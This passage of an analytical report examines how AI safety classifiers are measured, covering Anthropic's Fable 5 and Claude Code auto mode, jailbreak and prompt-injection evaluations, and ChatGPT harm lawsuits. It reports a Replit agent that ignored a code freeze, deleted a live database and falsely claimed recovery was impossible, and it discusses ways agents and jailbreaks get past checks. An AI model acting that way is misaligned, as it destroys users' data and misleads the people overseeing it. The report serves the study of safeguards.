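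The comparison with weaker models supports Anthropic's view, but Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion. It reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the retraining and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes this as a fragile truce. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also notes the company's admission that the classifier flagged more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more.

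The 99% shows that the repair worked on the fault it was meant to fix. It is weak evidence about other techniques, for the same reason that cross-validation overstates how well a classifier will do on unfamiliar data. A better test would have used bypasses the developers had never seen.

### Loosening the rules

Later changes mostly went in the other direction. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July with cyber safeguards that also handed flagged requests to Opus 4.8, but less often than Fable 5's did. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* adds that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and connected tools. A user can therefore trigger a fallback without typing anything suspicious.

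On 7 August, Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology classifier with a retrained version, after consulting experts and rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology should now usually reach Fable 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model, by then Opus 5, and the company says Fable 5 is therefore not yet usable for professional biology research.

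If the update created no new misses, at least 85% of the earlier fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic now considers acceptable. But a drop in fallbacks alone cannot show that the classifier became more accurate, because switching it off would have eliminated them. On misses, Anthropic says only that it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research.

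Fable 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because it changed the rules to let users ask the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. Most of what the Amazon researchers obtained in June was the kind of output Fable 5.1 is allowed to provide, although at the time it counted as a failure of the safeguards and helped to trigger the suspension. Comparing false-block and miss rates from before and after such a change requires applying the same rule to both.

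### Why misses are harder to count

Developers learn a lot about false blocks from public use, because the people affected can see them and have a reason to complain. Someone who gets forbidden help has no reason to complain, so developers find out about a miss only if a researcher reports it, they spot it in their records or somebody traces a harm back to the model.

Looking for them at random is expensive. Suppose the clinic's agent writes 100,000 replies, of which 1 in 1,000 breaks the rule, and the checker catches 90% of violations and wrongly stops 0.5% of harmless replies. The results would be:

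| | Violations | Harmless replies |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 90 | about 500 |
| Let through | 10 | about 99,400 |

A member of staff could find every false block by reading fewer than 600 blocked replies. To find all ten misses, she would have to read more than 99,000 replies that the checker let through. A random sample of 1,000 of those would most likely contain no misses.

The number of reported misses is also a poor guide to how many there are. If N is the number of requests, v the share that break the rule, m the miss rate and r the chance that someone discovers and reports a given miss, the expected number of reports is

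reports = N × v × m × r

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme for people to submit cyber jailbreaks, which should raise r. Reports could then increase even if m had fallen. A month with few reports may mean that the classifier is working or that nobody is looking for jailbreaks.

Complaints have a similar weakness, since they show that false blocks happen but not how often. Users can also be wrong about whether a block was justified. But the developer can at least check a complaint against the blocked request, whereas it may never learn of a miss.

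Anthropic now keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests and to identify false positives. ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it did not want Anthropic to keep its private questions.

Since one serious miss can outweigh many trivial ones, Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to grade jailbreaks. In the draft, a jailbreak's grade depends on how far it takes the attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily others could obtain the technique. The Amazon bypass would probably score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests with weaker models are right.

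### Auto mode: a classifier that approves actions

Anthropic has published miss rates for a different product, Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. Claude Code originally asked the user, by default, to approve each risky action. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic worried that many had stopped reading them. Others turned the requests off. In auto mode, a classifier reviews the actions instead of the user.

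Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes using a general model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as a classifier that applies written rules. More than 20 rules cover actions such as deleting data irreversibly, sending internal data outside the company or disabling logs. The classifier also checks whether the user authorised the action. A request to "clean up my branches", for instance, does not authorise the agent to delete a batch of them. The classifier does not check actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, or edits to files inside the project.

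The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to approve something. It also removes tool results, because they may contain prompt injections. If a web page contains instructions to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier never reads them, but it can still block the tool call because the user didn't ask for it. This filtering sometimes removes facts the classifier needs. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", for example, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up.

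Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs to the classifier. When the classifier also received the agent's explanations and the tool results, it was worse at recognising actions that went beyond what the user wanted. It missed the fewest violations when it received only tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

A separate probe scans tool results for prompt injections before the agent reads them. If it finds one, it adds a warning to the agent's context, so this part of the system depends on the main model following an instruction.

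### Miss rates on real actions

The transcript classifier works in two stages. The first stage quickly gives a yes-or-no answer and favours blocking. If it flags an action, the same model checks the action again, this time reasoning before it decides.

| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
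| 52 real actions that went too far | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage wrongly cleared about 11% of the dangerous actions that the first stage had flagged, according to the formula for two-stage systems. But it also removed about 95% of the false alarms.

With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Violations that nobody noticed could not enter the test set, and they may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

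In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised it. For example, a user might say "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier would treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to correct the problem by changing the prompt, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

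### When repeated denials stop the run

After a single block, the run continues. The agent receives the reason for the denial and an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three denials in a row or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and asks the user. If the agent is running unattended, the system terminates the process instead.

At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a run with 100 checked actions has about a 33% chance of at least one false block, assuming independent errors. Ending the run after any false block would make long tasks impractical. Under the actual rule, three independent false blocks in a row would almost never happen, although an agent that keeps proposing the same harmless action may well be wrongly blocked three times.

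As with the clinic's retries, the extra attempts also help an agent that keeps trying to do something dangerous. At a miss rate of 17%, at least one of three independent attempts would get through about 43% of the time. The calculation is pessimistic because, according to Anthropic, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed after a block, but it shows how much the system depends on the agent accepting the first denial.

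Counts of denials are hard to interpret on their own. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, one company reports that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May included a denial, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, mistaken denials alone would produce that figure if each session had 26 checked actions.

### Comparing the classifier with human reviewers

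In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) supports the decision with several studies, and an update dated 22 October announces that most other Claude apps will follow.

In the largest study, 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 sessions (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers also became less careful as the session went on, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

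These testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so having them review whatever it let through would hardly have helped. But they were not working on their own projects, and someone who could lose a real database might read more carefully. Anthropic gave no false-block rates for this comparison.

Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, possibly according to the task. Neither figure includes sessions that the safety systems failed to flag.

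Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, ran the kind of test on auto mode that Fable 5's retrained classifier lacked. It inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then gave auto mode's classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo tested the new version on attacks it had not shared. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Across both groups, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

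In another outside evaluation, Trajectory Labs ran 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Only 0.09% of attempts succeeded when the models ran without the classifier, so this result is weak evidence of the classifier's effect. The evaluation found stronger evidence for separate checks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time without a reviewer and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer.

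Auto mode did far worse in a stress test built from deliberately ambiguous tasks, summarised in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. It missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the user's authority (81.0%) and blocked 22 of 111 permitted ones (19.8%). Of the 115 misses, 64 were kinds of action that the classifier reviews, a miss rate of 70.3% for those kinds. The other 51 never reached the classifier because auto mode allows those kinds of action without a check. Lowering the classifier's threshold or retraining it could not have caught them.

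## Case reports: ignored instructions and warnings that stopped nothing

Auto mode's miss rates come from test sets in which researchers had counted the dangerous actions. A case report describes a single failure, usually in more detail than a test does. It can prove that the failure is possible and often reveals a cause, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from it without knowing how many times the same system worked. Published cases also overrepresent harmful failures, because few people write about an ignored instruction that did no harm.

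### A code freeze that existed only as text

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who start software companies. On the ninth day, he found that the agent had deleted his live database of business contacts.

Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025). Tom's Hardware quotes him calling this a "code and action freeze". SFist (2025) describes screenshots he posted in which the agent admitted ignoring a directive to show him all proposed changes before making them. The agent had also broken freezes before the deletion. In a post quoted in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, Lemkin complained that Replit had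 been "constantly ignoring code freezes".

The agent also wrote that it had "panicked". This doesn't establish why it deleted the database, because the explanation is more output from the same model, produced after Lemkin questioned it. Other things it told him were wrong, including its claim that recovery was impossible. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that Replit recovered the data. The freeze instruction may have dropped out of the model's context, or the model may have deleted the database with the instruction still there.

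Another cause, which is easier to trace, is that the agent had permission to delete the live database and only written instructions against doing so. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, reported that Replit's chief executive responded to the incident. Geeks Around Globe lists separate databases and safer rollback as the fixes. With separate databases, the agent normally works on a development copy and cannot reach the one that customers use.

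### Would a classifier have saved the database?

A classifier that read only the agent's replies could not have saved the database, because the agent deleted it with a command. A checker on tool calls, like auto mode's, would have had a better chance, but it would have needed context showing that the database was live and the freeze was in force. Deleting a database can be routine when it contains only test data.

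A permission limit was the better remedy, because software can enforce "Change nothing in the live database" exactly, as it can Ray's cap on transfers. The simplest way is to give the agent a database account that can read but not write. The database then rejects the deletion however the agent words the command, and whether or not the freeze is still in the model's context.

Separate databases would have been stronger protection than asking Lemkin to approve every change, given how readily Claude Code's users accepted such requests. Separate databases work even when nobody is paying attention, and the agent can keep working on its own copy of the data during a freeze.

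Permissions would not have stopped the agent from fabricating reports and user data, as Lemkin also accused it of doing, because an agent can do this within files it is allowed to edit. The false claim about recovery was harmful too, because he seems to have believed it. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that reverses database changes. A checker that saw only the agent's reply could not have detected that the claim was false. If ordinary software had shown Lemkin his available backups, he would not have needed to ask the agent.

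### A medical rule that users could override

Unlike Replit's agent, which broke a clear rule, the model involved in a February 2026 death may have been free to set its rule aside. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes a suit by the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy. They allege that OpenAI's GPT-4o drew up a schedule, which no doctor had approved, for stopping her seizure medication over about 25 days, and told her not to mention it at an appointment. According to their complaint, the medical examiner recorded the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

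The family's lawyers base part of their argument on the ranking of instructions in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook. They say that users cannot override its rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but that its guidance against regulated medical advice has lower authority. In their view, medication advice should have had the same hard limit.

If they are right about the ranking, the model may have applied its rules as written. A separate checker can compensate for a model that disobeys, but one given the same overly permissive rule and exception would also have let the schedule through.

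OpenAI had not answered in court when IBTimes UK reported the case. A spokesperson called the case heartbreaking and said that Wan had used a model that has since been discontinued.

A hard limit on medical advice would also block some legitimate questions. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. If a check wrongly stopped 0.1% of them, that would be more than 300,000 people a week. A rule against planning changes to prescribed medicines would be much narrower, and closer to the clinic's rule against naming a dose.

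### 377 flags and no ended conversation

In the best-known case involving a separate checker, it allegedly worked much of the time, but nothing happened as a result. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August.

In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with over 50% confidence and 23 with over 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The lawyers say that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

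If these figures are right, the threshold was not the main problem. A system that intervened only above 90% would still have intervened 23 times. A system that counted flags over time would also have intervened. Auto mode, for example, stops a coding agent and asks a person after 20 blocks in total, and by April, Raine's conversations were allegedly producing that many flags in a week.

A flag has no effect until somebody decides how to respond, and this decision is harder here than for the clinic. When the clinic's checker fires, the agent has broken a rule, but a flag on a user's message about suicide may mean only that the user is describing their distress, which they should be able to do. The score measures what the message is about, so someone still has to choose between blocking the message, giving a helpline number, making a phone call and doing nothing.

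TIME reports that OpenAI's guidelines from July 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm outright. Before releasing GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI changed them so that the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation", though it also must not encourage self-harm. One of the family's lawyers told TIME that the company did this to keep users engaged. Not abandoning someone in distress is also a reasonable clinical motive, and the guideline's wording fits either explanation. The guideline governs the main model, so it doesn't explain why the moderation system took no action.

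According to the complaint, the classifier also missed an alarming image that Raine uploaded on the morning he died, scoring it 0% for self-harm risk. No threshold would have caught that image, but a system that took account of earlier flags would have had plenty of other reasons to act. In a blog post published on the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content it should have, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity. OpenAI also acknowledged that safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

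The lawyers attribute the image's score to OpenAI's Moderation API, which outside developers can also use. If the lawyers ran the material through it after his death, the scores would show what OpenAI's classifier could detect, but not what the company knew at the time. The complaint alleges that OpenAI tracked the conversations in real time, a claim a court would have to settle.

The lawyers argue that OpenAI could have ended the chats, because ChatGPT refuses requests for copyrighted books and images of public figures. But in their image example, ChatGPT declines and then asks whether it can help with something else. This is good evidence that OpenAI could block a reply, but much weaker evidence that it could end a conversation. Blocking might have been enough for the family's argument, since their most serious allegations concern particular replies.

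### OpenAI's answer and where the case stands

In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI called Raine's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI also said he told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it (filing quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). Its lawyers say he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings, according to The Decoder. The family's lawyer disputes the company's account.

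OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted the chats selectively, and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. A December update adds that the family chose to keep only part of them sealed.

The two sides' main factual claims are compatible, because ChatGPT could have recommended help more than 100 times and still given harmful replies in between. In Fortune's (2025) summary of the family's version, the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. Counts of flags or referrals cannot establish what caused the death.

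No reported ruling has resolved these disputes, and the two orders described here concern only how to run the litigation. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), issued in February, placed Raine and 11 other cases against OpenAI in a coordinated proceeding, which Raine's family had opposed. The judge paused all 12 until a trial judge took over. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the new judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August.

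Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count eight new suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October. The number of suits is a poor measure of how often ChatGPT fails, because it also depends on publicity and on how many law firms are looking for clients.

### When ending the chat could do harm

The Raine family wants OpenAI to end conversations automatically when suicide or self-harm methods come up, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reports. But this might cut a person off during a crisis. Anthropic took that view when it told Claude not to end chats with users who might be at imminent risk.

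The disagreement is easier to see with the costs written out. Let x be the probability that the user is at serious risk. For a user who is, let a be the harm that ending the chat prevents by stopping bad replies, and b the harm it causes by leaving the person alone. Let c be the cost of cutting off a user who is not at risk. Ending the chat is worthwhile only if

x(a − b) > (1 − x)c

If a = 10, b = 4 and c = 1, the system should end the chat whenever x is above about 14%. If b is 9 instead, the threshold rises to 50%. If b is larger than a, the system should not end the chat at any value of x, even 99%. Making the classifier more accurate would not help people decide whether a or b is larger.

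Ending a chat prevents a great deal of harm if the main model is describing methods of self-harm, but it may prevent none if the model is listening and encouraging the user to call someone. The case for ending a chat therefore depends more on the model's replies than on how distressed the user is, which favours a checker that reads the replies.

The two sides are closer than they first appear. Mehrotra, a physician and professor at Brown University, told Fortune (2025) that he did not want cautious lawyers to make chatbots refuse anything containing the word "suicide". According to the Los Angeles Times, the family's demand covers only discussions of suicide methods. Replacing a reply about methods with a prepared message that includes a helpline number would block the same harmful text as ending the chat, but the conversation could continue. Ending the chat adds protection mainly if the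 model keeps producing such replies, and even then the user may open a new one.

In a statement on community safety, OpenAI says that it may revoke a user's access if it detects planning for violence, but that it gives a user in distress crisis resources and encourages them to contact professionals or people they trust. Cutting off someone who is planning an attack removes a tool and deprives him of little that deserves protection, so b is close to zero.

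### Helplines, safer models and people

A helpline referral is easy to give and does little harm when the classifier is wrong, so the classifier can trigger it at a low threshold. But the user has to act on it. According to OpenAI, Raine received more than 100 such suggestions. His death shows that a referral can fail even when the system repeats it many times, which is a reason to do something different after the tenth one. One death cannot show that referrals don't work in general, because people who called a helpline and recovered do not appear in lawsuits.

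Switching models lets a conversation continue with one that should respond better. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* says that ChatGPT now moves sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. The replacement has to be better at the task here, whereas Fable 5's fallback is a less capable model. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on its default model and reports 65–80% fewer replies that fall short of its standards.

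The reduction is large, but OpenAI measured it against its own standards, and it describes the model's replies, not what happened to users. The percentage reduction is also smaller over a long conversation. If a 70% reduction took bad replies from 1% to 0.3%, the share of 100-reply conversations with at least one bad reply would fall from 63% to 26%, assuming independent errors. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes later updates for risks that emerge gradually, which single-message checks are likely to miss.

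Only a person can visit, phone a relative or call an ambulance on their own judgement. Mehrotra notes that a doctor who thinks a patient is at high risk has a responsibility to intervene and can even restrict the patient's liberty. Chatbots, he notes, have no such responsibility. Shelby Rowe, a suicide-prevention expert quoted in eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*, doubts that AI can recognise distress with enough nuance, but warns that human moderation would raise privacy concerns.

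The number of users also makes human review difficult. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. If a classifier wrongly sent 1 in 10,000 of them to a human reviewer each week, it would create about 90,000 unnecessary reviews. At ten minutes each, these would occupy 375 people working 40 hours a week, and reviewing the users who were really at risk would take more people still.

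OpenAI has mostly tried to bring in people the user already knows. Since September 2025, parents who use its parental controls have been able to get safety notifications about their teenagers. In February 2026, the company said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact to receive alerts. It had earlier considered a network of licensed professionals that users could reach through ChatGPT, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

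An alert reaches a parent only if the family has set up the controls and the classifier recognises the danger. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports a lawsuit over a death in April 2026, after the controls had become available. The parents allege that 23 days before he died, their son asked ChatGPT about ending his life, and that nobody warned them. As in the Raine case, they say OpenAI could flag dangerous conversations but did not intervene.

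Direct comparisons of these responses are scarce. Brand, Amaro and Rousmaniere, who developed a way to assess language models against clinical guidelines on suicide risk, observe that few studies have adapted such guidelines to language models. A convincing comparison would follow users after a referral, a change of model or a handover to find out whether they got help. Researchers could not ethically withhold support from a control group of people at risk, but they could compare two reasonable responses.

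The clinic has an easier choice than OpenAI because it has staff. If a caller says she has taken too many tablets, ordinary software can transfer her to a nurse as soon as the checker flags the call, without waiting for the main model to use its transfer tool. Outside opening hours, the software can connect her to an emergency line. By default, ElevenLabs ends the call when a guardrail is triggered, which would be the worst option for her.
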